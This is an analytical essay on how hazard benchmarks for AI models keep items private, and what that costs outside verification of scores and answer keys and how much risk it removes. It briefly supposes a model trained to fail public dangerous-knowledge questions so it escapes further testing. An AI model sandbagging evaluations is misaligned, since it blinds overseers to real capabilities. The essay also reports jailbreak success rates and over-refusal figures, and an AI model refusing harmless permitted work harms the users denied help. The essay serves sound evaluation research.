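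Researchers without access to the private questions can tune a method on one random half of the public set and report its score on the other. This protects against accidental over-tuning, but not against a developer who trains on both halves. The benchmark's creators could then run only the finished method on the random holdout and the hazard-withheld set, which limits how often they use their private questions.

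Li and colleagues also suggest a use for WMDP that requires less precision. Models that score above some threshold could go on to more thorough tests, such as an examination by biosecurity experts. A score inflated by contamination would then mostly lead to unnecessary tests. Training a model to fail the public questions is more dangerous, because the model would escape further testing. If evaluators can use their withheld questions on only a few models, they should include those with suspiciously low public scores, such as a new model that does well in general biology but scores close to 25% on WMDP.

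## What outsiders can no longer check

Someone who doubts a published score can rerun the test on the same model to see whether the score matches, or check the answer key for errors. They can also read the questions to judge construct validity, which is whether the questions measure the danger they are meant to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators, recommends inspecting test items by hand where possible. It also notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces contamination. However, keeping them private also prevents most people from inspecting them.

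Each check needs different parts of the item, so each form of partial release rules out different checks.

| What the authors release | Rerun the test | Check the answer key | Judge what the questions measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitized subset, with keys and explanations | Yes, on the subset | Yes, on the subset | Yes, except for the most dangerous items |
| All questions and keys, no explanations | Yes | Yes, but slowly | Yes |
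| Questions with hashed answers | Yes, if the wording matches exactly | Hardly at all | Yes |
| Questions only | No | No | Yes |
| Templates with placeholders | No | No | Roughly |
| Everything, under gated access | Vetted researchers only | Vetted researchers only | Vetted researchers only |
| Scores and a description | No | No | Only from the description |

Hashed answers are nearly useless for checking an answer key. If an expert hashes her own answer and it doesn't match the published hash, she can't tell whether she is wrong, she worded the answer differently, or the key is wrong.

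Rerunning a test doesn't reveal errors in its answer key. Everyone who uses the key will mark the same right answers as wrong, so their scores will agree.

### What a wrong key does to a hazard score

Suppose the brewery has 100 four-option questions and the key is wrong on 20 of them. A model knows the answers to 80% of the questions, spread evenly across the correctly keyed and miskeyed ones, and guesses the rest. It would average 85% with a correct key but averages 69% with this one, because it gets no credit for the 16 miskeyed questions it knows the answers to. A model that guesses every answer would average 25% with either key.

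Errors in the answer key therefore lower the scores of strong models much more than those of weak ones. On a hazard benchmark, this makes the most capable models look safer than they are. If the brewery had decided to add safeguards to any model that scored above 75%, this one would not get them. A comparison with human experts is more robust, because testers mark the experts against the same faulty key.

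### FrontierMath's corrections

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. It isn't a hazard benchmark, but outsiders have the same difficulty checking it because almost all of its problems are private. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June 2026 that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the set. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public.

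Epoch AI had expected far fewer errors. It had asked mathematicians to review a random subsample of the problems a second time, and reported that about 1 in 20 needed correction. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* gives the error rate estimated at the original release as 7%, counting fatal ambiguities in the problem statements and faults in the answer keys or marking scripts.

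The larger number came from an AI-assisted review. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and planned a thorough human review before releasing corrected scores. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the errors as "small but critical".

The early and late figures may not count exactly the same faults, and the benchmark grew in between. If they are comparable, the second reviewers had found only about one error in eight. That low rate is plausible because a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. A reviewer with less time can check whether the author's solution looks reasonable, but will miss a small error in it.

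Epoch had earlier found errors with two of the hardest problems while evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that one error was in the marking program, so Epoch could mark the old replies again. The other was in the problem statement, so Epoch corrected it and reran every model that had scored above 10% on that tier. GPT-5.2 Pro gained credit for both problems, which were together worth about four percentage points on a set of 48.

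The June revision of FrontierMath raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models largely unchanged. The earlier scores were therefore still mostly reliable for finding the best model, but they understated how much mathematics models could do. Hazard benchmarks are mostly used to judge how much a model can do, because a developer wants to know whether its model has reached a dangerous level, whatever its rivals can do.

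FrontierMath also shows that a private test can be corrected, as long as its owner keeps looking for errors. But outsiders could do almost nothing to speed up the corrections, and they have to trust Epoch's count of the errors. OpenAI, however, paid for the benchmark, and according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, it had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the lower tiers and 28 of the 48 in the top tier before the revision. OpenAI could therefore have checked most of the answer key that Epoch used to grade OpenAI's models, but its competitors could not.

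### An audit of public answers

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 2,500 difficult questions on dozens of subjects. The questions, answers and explanations are public, so anyone can audit them without permission. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, tried its agents on the chemistry and biology questions and noticed that some of the published answers looked wrong.

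FutureHouse then used one of its own agents, together with independent experts, to check the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*). They found that published research supported about half the answers and directly contradicted about 30%, while the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. *About 30% of Humanity’s Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) quotes FutureHouse's exact figure for the contradicted answers, 29% with a margin of error of 3.7 points.

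Some of these errors would have been hard to find without the explanations. One question asks how long a single-dose ampule of medicine stays usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The keyed answer is one hour, and the explanation cites a US pharmacy standard. The auditors read the standard and concluded that the one-hour limit applied to vials, while ampules had to be used immediately. According to another explanation, several papers had recorded adult snakeflies feeding on nectar. The auditors looked for such papers and found none.

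Outsiders could find other errors from the question and answer key alone. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the answer key gives oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of it have ever been made, that it would probably be a solid, and that geologists don't count it as terrestrial matter.

FutureHouse blamed how the exam was put together. Question writers had to show that leading models got their questions wrong, and reviewers didn't have to verify an explanation fully if that would take more than five minutes. The first rule favours wrong answer keys, because a model that answers a miskeyed question correctly appears to fail it. Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys. Models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly, so 190 of the 950 survive. If the models' answers never match the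 wrong keys, all 50 miskeyed questions survive too. This filter alone raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to 21%.

Selecting hazard benchmark questions for difficulty can cause the same problem. SecureBio dropped virology questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, and a question with a wrong answer key would be more likely to pass that filter. SecureBio's expert reviewers should have caught many such questions, but outsiders can't count the ones they missed.

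The exam's creators responded to the audit by rechecking a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. These rates are still high, and the gap between 18% and 29% may partly reflect how strict the rules were for calling an answer wrong. Readers can look up the disputed questions and decide for themselves, but they can't do that for the 135 problems Epoch corrected, except for any that are public.

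Publishing a benchmark doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it closely. The month after the exam was announced, its co-creator Scale AI offered rewards for reports of major errors, according to the company's *Humanity's Last Exam Results*. Many errors evidently remained when FutureHouse published its audit that July. FutureHouse came across them because it was testing its own agents on the exam, and a small hazard benchmark might not get such close attention.

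### The botulinum toxin sequence

In 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, of California's public health department, reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that bacteria from a baby with botulism produced a new type of botulinum toxin. Doctors treat botulism with antitoxins matched to the known types, A to G, but these worked poorly against the new toxin in the California tests. Because no effective treatment seemed to exist, the researchers withheld the toxin's gene sequence, which scientists would normally publish with such a claim. The finding later proved less alarming than they had thought.

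Other scientists couldn't compare the gene with those of the known toxins, an obvious first check on a claim to have found a new one. Susan Maslanka and her colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later made the comparison, and reported in the same journal in 2016 that the toxin resembled a hybrid of types A and F. They also tested it in mice and nerve cells, and found that existing antitoxins against type A neutralised it completely. The sequence is now public.

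The main reason for withholding the sequence was a claim that the sequence would have helped others to question. Its similarity to type A suggested that type A antitoxin might work, so publishing it would have raised the question sooner. To answer the question, an independent group with the bacteria and a suitable laboratory still had to test the antitoxin on the toxin.

A question may be withheld from the public release of a hazard benchmark because its answer could help someone cause harm. If the answer is wrong, withholding it protects nothing, but outsiders can't point out the error because they can't see the question or its answer.

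### What developers could publish instead

If the items must stay private, their owners can still publish information about them. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposes what information each audience should receive.

| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | General methods, overall scores, limitations, one example question |
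| 2 | Trusted networks, such as other developers, government agencies and known researchers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results |
| 3 | Those responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the model's developer | Private datasets, specific weaknesses of a model |

The public part would give readers much of what they need to understand a score, but little of what they need to challenge it. To judge whether the questions measure a danger, readers need to know what the danger is supposed to be, and the full threat model is in tier 2. Even members of the trusted networks wouldn't normally get the questions, though the Forum says that sharing them there may sometimes be worthwhile.

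The tier can also depend on the result. The Forum reports that some experts want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to test that claim and the details are less likely to help an attacker. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer may publish little beyond the risk level. This is a sensible way to limit harm, but readers would know least about the most worrying results. They could also take an unusually thin report as a hint that the result was bad.

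STREAM is a checklist of what developers should include about tests of chemical and biological knowledge in the reports they publish with new models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the checklist. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. No report gave an example question, a full account of how testers had got the best performance out of the model, or a concrete result that would have proved its conclusions wrong.

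Much of the missing information would have been safe to publish. Gemini's report, for instance, omitted the scores of human experts. Reed and colleagues added them and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. Readers need the experts' average to tell whether a score is alarming, and an attacker learns almost nothing from it.

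Under the checklist, Reed and colleagues also count an item as reported if the developer says it is withholding details for security reasons and a third party has vouched for it. SecureBio has a similar rule of stating whether redactions affect its conclusions, but there the author gives the assurance.

### What one example question can tell a reader

The Claude Opus 4 report included results from "Bioweapons knowledge questions", a private 33-question test that it described as covering biological weapons and specific steps towards making them. Reed and colleagues complain that readers can't interpret results described so briefly. The questions might ask for single facts or for a plan, and a general summary might be enough to score or fine technical detail might be required. A high score would mean something different in each case. The test is also small, with a margin of error of about 17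 percentage points for a model that scores 50%.

Both STREAM and the Frontier Model Forum ask for an example question, with hazardous details removed if necessary. The Forum suggests removing the name of the virus, for instance. If the brewery published its stalled-ale question without the two temperatures, readers could still see that it asks for a diagnosis from several clues and has a single correct answer. They could also judge roughly how much a beginner would have to know. Reed and colleagues argue that a single example risks little contamination. This seems right, since memorising it would raise a model's score on 33 questions by at most three points.

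A published example shows what kind of test it is, but it is poor evidence that the test is sound, because authors will naturally choose a question they are proud of and have checked carefully. Even a randomly chosen question is weak evidence about the rest. If 42% of a test's questions had errors, as in FrontierMath, a random example would still be free of errors 58% of the time.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the Canadian government department ISED, suggests a weaker form of disclosure for dangerous datasets, in which evaluators explain how they created and validated the dataset, describe its general features and perhaps add synthetic examples. A synthetic example is safer than a redacted question because it has no removed details to reconstruct. But readers have to trust that it resembles the real questions, and they can't use it to find errors in the real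 test's answer key.

### What a description of the method can tell a reader

A careful description of how authors wrote and checked their questions can reveal a bad process. The public description of *Humanity's Last Exam* showed that reviewers could stop checking after five minutes, so readers had reason to expect errors before FutureHouse counted them.

A description is less useful for confirming that a process was good. FrontierMath's true error rate was probably several times higher than the reported rate of about 5%, although what Epoch published would have reassured a reader. Epoch reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem and that others had reviewed a sample again, and the reported error rate was similar to that of other well-known benchmarks.

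Readers can misread a score even when the test is described accurately. OpenAI stated in its o3 report that it had used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks a single answer. On that version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested that the new model was no better. SecureBio later tested both models on its own, harder version, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The single-answer version may have been too easy to show the difference. Readers who knew the format might have suspected this, but they could not have checked without the questions.

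### When authors withhold results too

Authors sometimes withhold part of the results as well as questions. In October 2026, MLCommons, an organisation that develops shared AI benchmarks, published a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight downloadable systems with 24 harmful requests in each of 11 categories, such as hate and indiscriminate weapons. Each request was put to the systems both directly and inside jailbreaks. On average, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% for direct requests to 18.7% for jailbreaks.

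Readers can see each system's overall result and each category's average across all eight systems, but not each system's result in each category. If the average rate of unsafe replies about weapons were 20%, every system might give unsafe replies 20% of the time, or two might do so 80% of the time and the other six never. In the second case, a company choosing a model to build on would badly want to know which two to avoid, but an attacker could use the same information to decide which models to use.

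The main reason Maple and colleagues give for withholding these figures in this release is that they can't yet calculate sound margins of error, rather than the danger. At a member organisation's suggestion, they decided to publish results this sensitive only with such margins. The AI models that judge the replies make more errors than MLCommons' target allows, and they return only "violating" or "non-violating", without a confidence level. The number of original requests is also small. If each of the 24 requests in a category went through the 11 jailbreaks that counted towards the results, a system would receive 264 prompts. If these were independent, the margin would be about 6 points for a system that failed half of them. But 11 versions of one request have a lot in common, and if they always succeeded or failed together, the margin would be 20 points. The right margin is somewhere between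 these two figures, before allowing for the judging errors.

This is a good reason not to rank systems on such figures, because a company could lose customers over a difference due to chance. It is a weaker reason for publishing the averages, because averaging over eight systems reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct judges that lean one way. Maple and colleagues found that their judges tended to call safe replies unsafe, and this bias also affects the averages for each category.

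Maple and colleagues plan to publish each system's results by category once they can give margins of error, but even then they expect to keep the weapons results averaged. They see the worst possible outcomes in the weapons category, where specialised knowledge is an obstacle for attackers. They expect to publish each system's results for child sexual exploitation, because child-safety experts told them that organisations working on the problem would find these useful. Readers who want to compare systems on weapons will have to use another test, which is possible here because anyone can download the eight systems.

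### What an independent evaluator can replace

An outside evaluator who holds the items can in principle make all three checks for everyone else, but evaluators mostly rerun tests. Epoch had run FrontierMath on many models by the time it found that two-fifths of the problems were faulty. It was independent of most of the companies it tested, but that didn't help because the faults were in its own questions. Independence from the people who wrote the test is more useful for finding such faults.

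MLCommons shows its prompts, replies and marking records only to authorised auditors and researchers. By the time of release, one of its member organisations had used this access to review the jailbreaks. However, a member is less independent than an outside group, and the review checked whether the jailbreaks work as intended, not whether the judges marked the replies correctly.

Auditing the answer key of a private hazard benchmark wouldn't take a large team. If the true error rate were around 40%, a random sample of about 90 questions would estimate it to within 10 points. At an hour per question, that is a little over two weeks' work for one expert. The auditors should choose the questions themselves and work out their own answers before they see the key. The owner can then publish the error rate and how much each tested model's score would change, without revealing any questions.

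Random sampling doesn't correct for errors that the auditors overlook, as probably happened in Epoch's second reviews. The owner can measure how often auditors miss errors by putting wrong answers in the key for some additional questions, without telling the auditors which ones. If the auditors find errors in 10% of the ordinary sample but catch only half the planted ones, the true error rate is probably nearer 20%.

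AI models seem to be good at finding errors in benchmark questions, judging by the FrontierMath review, and they make it practical to check every question instead of a sample. But the auditor should run a downloadable model on its own machines, even if that finds fewer errors, because using a hosted model would expose the withheld questions to another company. Experts can then check whatever the model flags.

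Auditors have a harder time settling whether the questions measure the claimed danger, because experts can disagree even after reading every item. Readers can see that disagreement and take sides when the items are public, but with private items they usually get one paragraph of conclusions from people the owner chose. The owner could at least let the auditors publish their objections without its approval, apart from a check for hazardous details. STREAM recommends that developers report notable disagreements over what their results mean, which does not weaken security as long as the objection can be stated without quoting the question.

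## How much study-guide risk withholding removes

Withholding benchmark items deprives outsiders of several ways to check the benchmark, but it should also make the benchmark less helpful to attackers. How much less depends on what an attacker would learn from the questions.

| What the attacker gets | The same gain in brewing | What a sanitized subset still provides |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | A rival learns that cold makes ale yeast go dormant | Every fact in the published items |
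| Confirmation | He checks a chatbot's diagnosis against the answer key | Confirmation for the published items, if they come with a key |
| A list of topics worth learning | He sees that experts care about stalled fermentation | Most topics, and sometimes a visible gap where the authors removed one |
| A test of a person or a model | He finds out whether a job applicant knows brewing | Nearly all of it |

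Withholding some of the items does least to prevent attackers from using the set as a test. Someone who guesses has less than a one in 1,000 chance of getting 12 or more of 20 four-option questions right, so a rival brewery could expose a bluffing applicant with 20 published questions. Comparing models is just as easy. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's developers used WMDP's public chemistry questions to assess their model, and an attacker could do the same with any model he can download. Li and colleagues ran two models on their withheld questions, and each scored about the same on them as on the public ones. The public questions are therefore a good substitute for the withheld ones, both for researchers and for an attacker choosing a model.

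An attacker might also use the questions to train a model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) calls datasets for evaluating dangerous capabilities dual-use for this reason. Bricman considers the argument that a model trained to reach the right answers would be more dangerous than the answers, because it would be a more general tool. His hashed answers make such training harder, since a nearly correct answer fails to match the hash just as a wrong one does. But an attacker could probably teach a model more with scientific papers than with a thousand exam questions. The questions would mostly be useful for checking whether the training had worked.

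### A simple model of the remaining risk

Let the value of an item be the amount by which it helps an attacker. If publishing the whole set would give attackers 100 units of value, then after partial release

remaining risk = value of public items + chance of a leak × value of withheld items

The table applies this to a benchmark that withholds 9% of its items. All the numbers are invented.

| Share of the value in the withheld 9% | Chance of a leak | Remaining risk |
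|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 40 + 6 = 46% |
| 60% | 0% | 40 + 0 = 40% |
| 60% | 50% | 40 + 30 = 70% |
| 80% | 10% | 20 + 8 = 28% |
| 9% (value spread evenly) | 10% | 91 + 0.9 = about 92% |

Choosing the right items matters more here than perfect security. If the withheld items account for 60% of the benchmark's value to an attacker, eliminating a 10% chance of a leak removes six more points of risk. Withholding items that account for 80% of the value, with the leak chance still at 10%, removes 18 more. But 60% is already a strong assumption, because it means the average withheld item is about 15 times as valuable to an attacker as the average public one. Any dangerous items that reviewers miss also add to the public items' share of the value. Li and colleagues don't estimate how much of WMDP's danger was in the 122 questions they withheld.

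The chance of a leak has to cover the whole period in which the items would be useful. At 2% a year, it reaches about 10% after five years and 18% after ten. A leak may also do more damage than the formula implies, because the withheld file contains only the items that experts consider worst. In a fully public set, an attacker would have to find them among all the others. If this sorting made the withheld items 50% more useful to an attacker, the remaining risk would be 49% instead of 46%.

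The formula also adds up values as if each item helped an attacker on its own, but some items are dangerous mainly in combination. If an attacker needs something in the withheld items, the only remaining risk is the 10% chance that they leak. If the public items are enough, withholding the others removes no risk. The 46% figure describes neither case, so authors should check whether the withheld items contain anything an attacker needs.

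### If the facts are already public

One argument against withholding is that the facts are already published. For example, many of WMDP's biology questions come from open-access papers, which an attacker can read.

A benchmark's study-guide risk should be measured against what an attacker could do without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes this standard for AI models, defining harmful uplift as the advantage a determined user gains over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. By the same standard, a question set could help an attacker even if every fact in it were public, because its authors have collected the facts, selected them and had experts confirm them. Marshall and colleagues describe biomedical research as tens of millions of articles, of which only a tiny fraction concern methods that could lead to catastrophe. At least two experts from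 different organisations checked each WMDP question. Li and colleagues concede that WMDP "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use", and rely on removing sensitive questions to reduce that risk.

The added help may still be small. Its production cost gives a rough idea of how much it is worth to an attacker. WMDP cost more than $200,000 for 4,157 questions, or at least $48 each. At that rate, the 1,273 biology questions in the later version cost about $61,000. Some of that money paid for wrong answer options, which an attacker hardly needs. But an attacker can't openly hire virologists, so the same work might cost him more.

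Another way to estimate the benchmark's value as a study guide is by the time it would save. Suppose a beginner needs 90 minutes to find and check one fact. If he needed all 1,273 answers, the benchmark would save him about 1,900 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. If he needed only 20, it would save him at most 30 hours, because he would first have to find those 20 among the rest. A good chatbot would reduce both figures. Two people who agree on how much time each answer saves could still differ more than sixtyfold on the value of the set if they disagree about how many answers a beginner needs.

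Prior publication can even strengthen the case for withholding. Suppose a benchmark has 100 units of value to attackers, 60 of them in the withheld items, and attackers could get 90% of the public items' value elsewhere but only 30% of the withheld items' value. Publishing everything would then add 4 units through the public items and 42 through the others. With a 10% chance of a leak, withholding would cut the expected total from 46 units to 8.2, or 18% of the added risk. If the same share of both kinds were available elsewhere, 46% of the added risk would remain, though that risk would be smaller than if nothing had been published before. Withholding is pointless only if the withheld items add almost nothing to what attackers can already get.

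BioTIER's results partly support that possibility. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse from ordinary users, answering each in at least four of ten attempts. Six models together answered 388. Marshall and colleagues did not assess whether the answers were accurate or useful, so these counts are an upper limit on what an attacker could learn. Still, someone who already knows what to ask can usually get some kind of answer.

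Beam's developers defend their model with a similar argument, calling its contribution to biological-weapons capability immaterial compared with models that anyone can already download. They are judging their own product, but they do cite a trial with human participants. Authors who defend a public question set in this way should provide comparable evidence and consider what other benchmarks have already released. If ten benchmarks each made attackers 2% more capable than before, each increase would look negligible, but the total increase would be 22%.

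### What labels and gaps reveal

The opposite objection is that even the sanitized part is unsafe, because its labels and gaps point to what the authors removed.

The WMDP paper lists 22 categories and the number of questions in each, but labels this broad reveal little. A reader might learn only that making a chemical involves a purification stage, for example. Deleting the labels from published questions would also do little good, because a chatbot could sort the questions by topic in minutes. Authors have more reason to hide the labels and counts of the withheld items.

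Suppose the brewery announces that it wrote 25 questions on each of eight topics. It publishes all 25 on six topics, 24 on bottling and 6 on yeast storage. A rival can subtract and see that 19 of the 20 withheld questions are about yeast storage. He still doesn't know the questions themselves, but he can study one topic instead of eight. Hiding the original counts would make this harder, but outsiders need them to correct public scores for the changed mix of topics.

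Without those counts, a gap is weaker evidence that a topic is dangerous. Suppose a benchmark has 20 topics, four of which have unusually few questions. Reviewers cut dangerous questions from one, and the developers couldn't find enough experts to write questions for the other three. An attacker who picks one of the four has only a 25% chance of finding the dangerous topic. WMDP also has gaps that don't indicate danger, such as its lack of questions on most defensive knowledge. Li and colleagues report the 122 removed questions only as a total for biology, so an attacker can learn very little about which topics they came from.

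The model can include inference as the share of the withheld value that an attacker could reconstruct without a leak. If an attacker could reconstruct 30% of that value from labels, gaps and chatbots, the remaining risk would rise from 46% to 62%. This would weaken protection substantially, but withholding would still remove more than a third of the risk. The possibility of inference is therefore a better reason to hide revealing counts than to keep the whole benchmark private.

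Marshall and colleagues publish the names and short descriptions of BioTIER's themes, including the most dangerous ones. But when they report which dangerous themes models fail to refuse, they replace the names with codes. They evidently consider a list of dangerous subjects less sensitive than a list of the ones models will currently help with. This seems reasonable, because an attacker could use the second list to find where to get an answer, although they do not measure either risk.

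### What coarser labels would cost researchers

The four models that did best on BioTIER's dangerous prompts refused 94–96% of them. More than two-fifths of the failures fell under a single unnamed theme, which SecureBio would have missed if it had sorted its results only by risk set. The theme labels also help explain excessive caution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, and its refusals were concentrated in themes close to dangerous subjects. Its developer therefore has more reason to adjust what the model refuses near those subjects than to change how it handles biology in general.

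Some useful labels don't name a subject. Marshall and colleagues scored each prompt for practicality and found that Anthropic's models refused conceptual questions more often than other developers' models did. An attacker would learn almost nothing about what to study from results broken down by practicality.

Codes can preserve some of the information in fine labels. Each BioDisclose record has an identifier that gives its domain, scenario, request style and wording variant, and Zhu and colleagues keep these identifiers even where they redact the text. Without the scenario codes, a researcher would have to treat all 480 prompts as independent, and the margin of error for Gemini 3.1 Pro would be only about a third as wide as the published one.

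A developer can tell from a code that its model does badly on scenario 14, but not what to fix. The benchmark's owner could explain the codes to the developer and vetted researchers, and publish only broad topic names.

Very fine labels are often of limited use to researchers. If a topic has 25 questions, a score of 50% on it has a margin of error of about 20 points. Merging four such topics reduces the margin to about 10 points and gives attackers a less detailed list. But a merged score can hide a severe failure in one topic, such as the one BioTIER found, that would be obvious from even a few questions on that topic.

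### The missing experiment

Neither Li and colleagues nor Marshall and colleagues report an experiment comparing what people gain from a full hazard benchmark with what they gain from a sanitized one. Such a study may exist elsewhere, perhaps unpublished. But *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* describes a lack of research even on the broader question of how much AI models help people cause harm.

Researchers could start with a harmless subject such as brewing. They would write 200 questions, ask experts to pick the 18 most revealing, and randomly assign beginners to three groups with the same study time, internet access and AI model. Judges who didn't know the group assignments would then score the beginners on diagnosing and fixing real brewing faults, some of which would require the withheld knowledge. Testing them on the same 200 questions would mostly show who had memorised the answers. The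 scores below are invented.

| Study material | Average score on the practical task | Gain from the questions |
|---|---|---|
| No question set | 40 | – |
| Sanitized subset, 182 questions | 46 | 6 |
| Full set, 200 questions | 55 | 15 |

Here the sanitized subset provides 6 of the 15 points, so 40% of the benefit remains before allowing for leaks. A fourth group could get the sanitized subset and the original topic counts, to measure how much people can learn from the gaps.

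The study would have to be large. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 40% figure would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points with 100 people per group, and still about 12 with 400.

The practical task also has to be easy enough for some beginners to make progress. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), in which some novices had an AI model's help with laboratory work relevant to virology. It found no statistically significant overall benefit, but so many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could have missed a real benefit. The novices with AI help showed signs of doing better on some steps. A brewing study should therefore give credit for partial success.

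Results from a study of a harmless subject may still be a poor guide to a dangerous one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that findings from harmless tasks don't readily carry over to malicious ones, where methods are obscure and the main concern is the most determined user. To approximate such users, researchers could offer prizes and analyse the best performers separately, but they would also need to repeat the study in several subjects. If withholding removed 60% of the benefit in brewing and 20% in watch repair, neither figure would be a reliable estimate for virology.

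Smaller studies could use real hazard benchmarks. Researchers could time biologists without virology training as they use a search engine and a chatbot to find the answers to a sample of public WMDP questions. This would show how much work the benchmark saves, without releasing any new questions.

To measure how useful the questions are for training, researchers could train one copy of a small model on the public items and another on the full set, then compare them on dangerous questions that neither had seen. They would have to do this on isolated machines. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* warns that deliberately training dangerous models is risky even for safety research. A model too weak to help an attacker would be safer, but its results might not apply to a stronger one.
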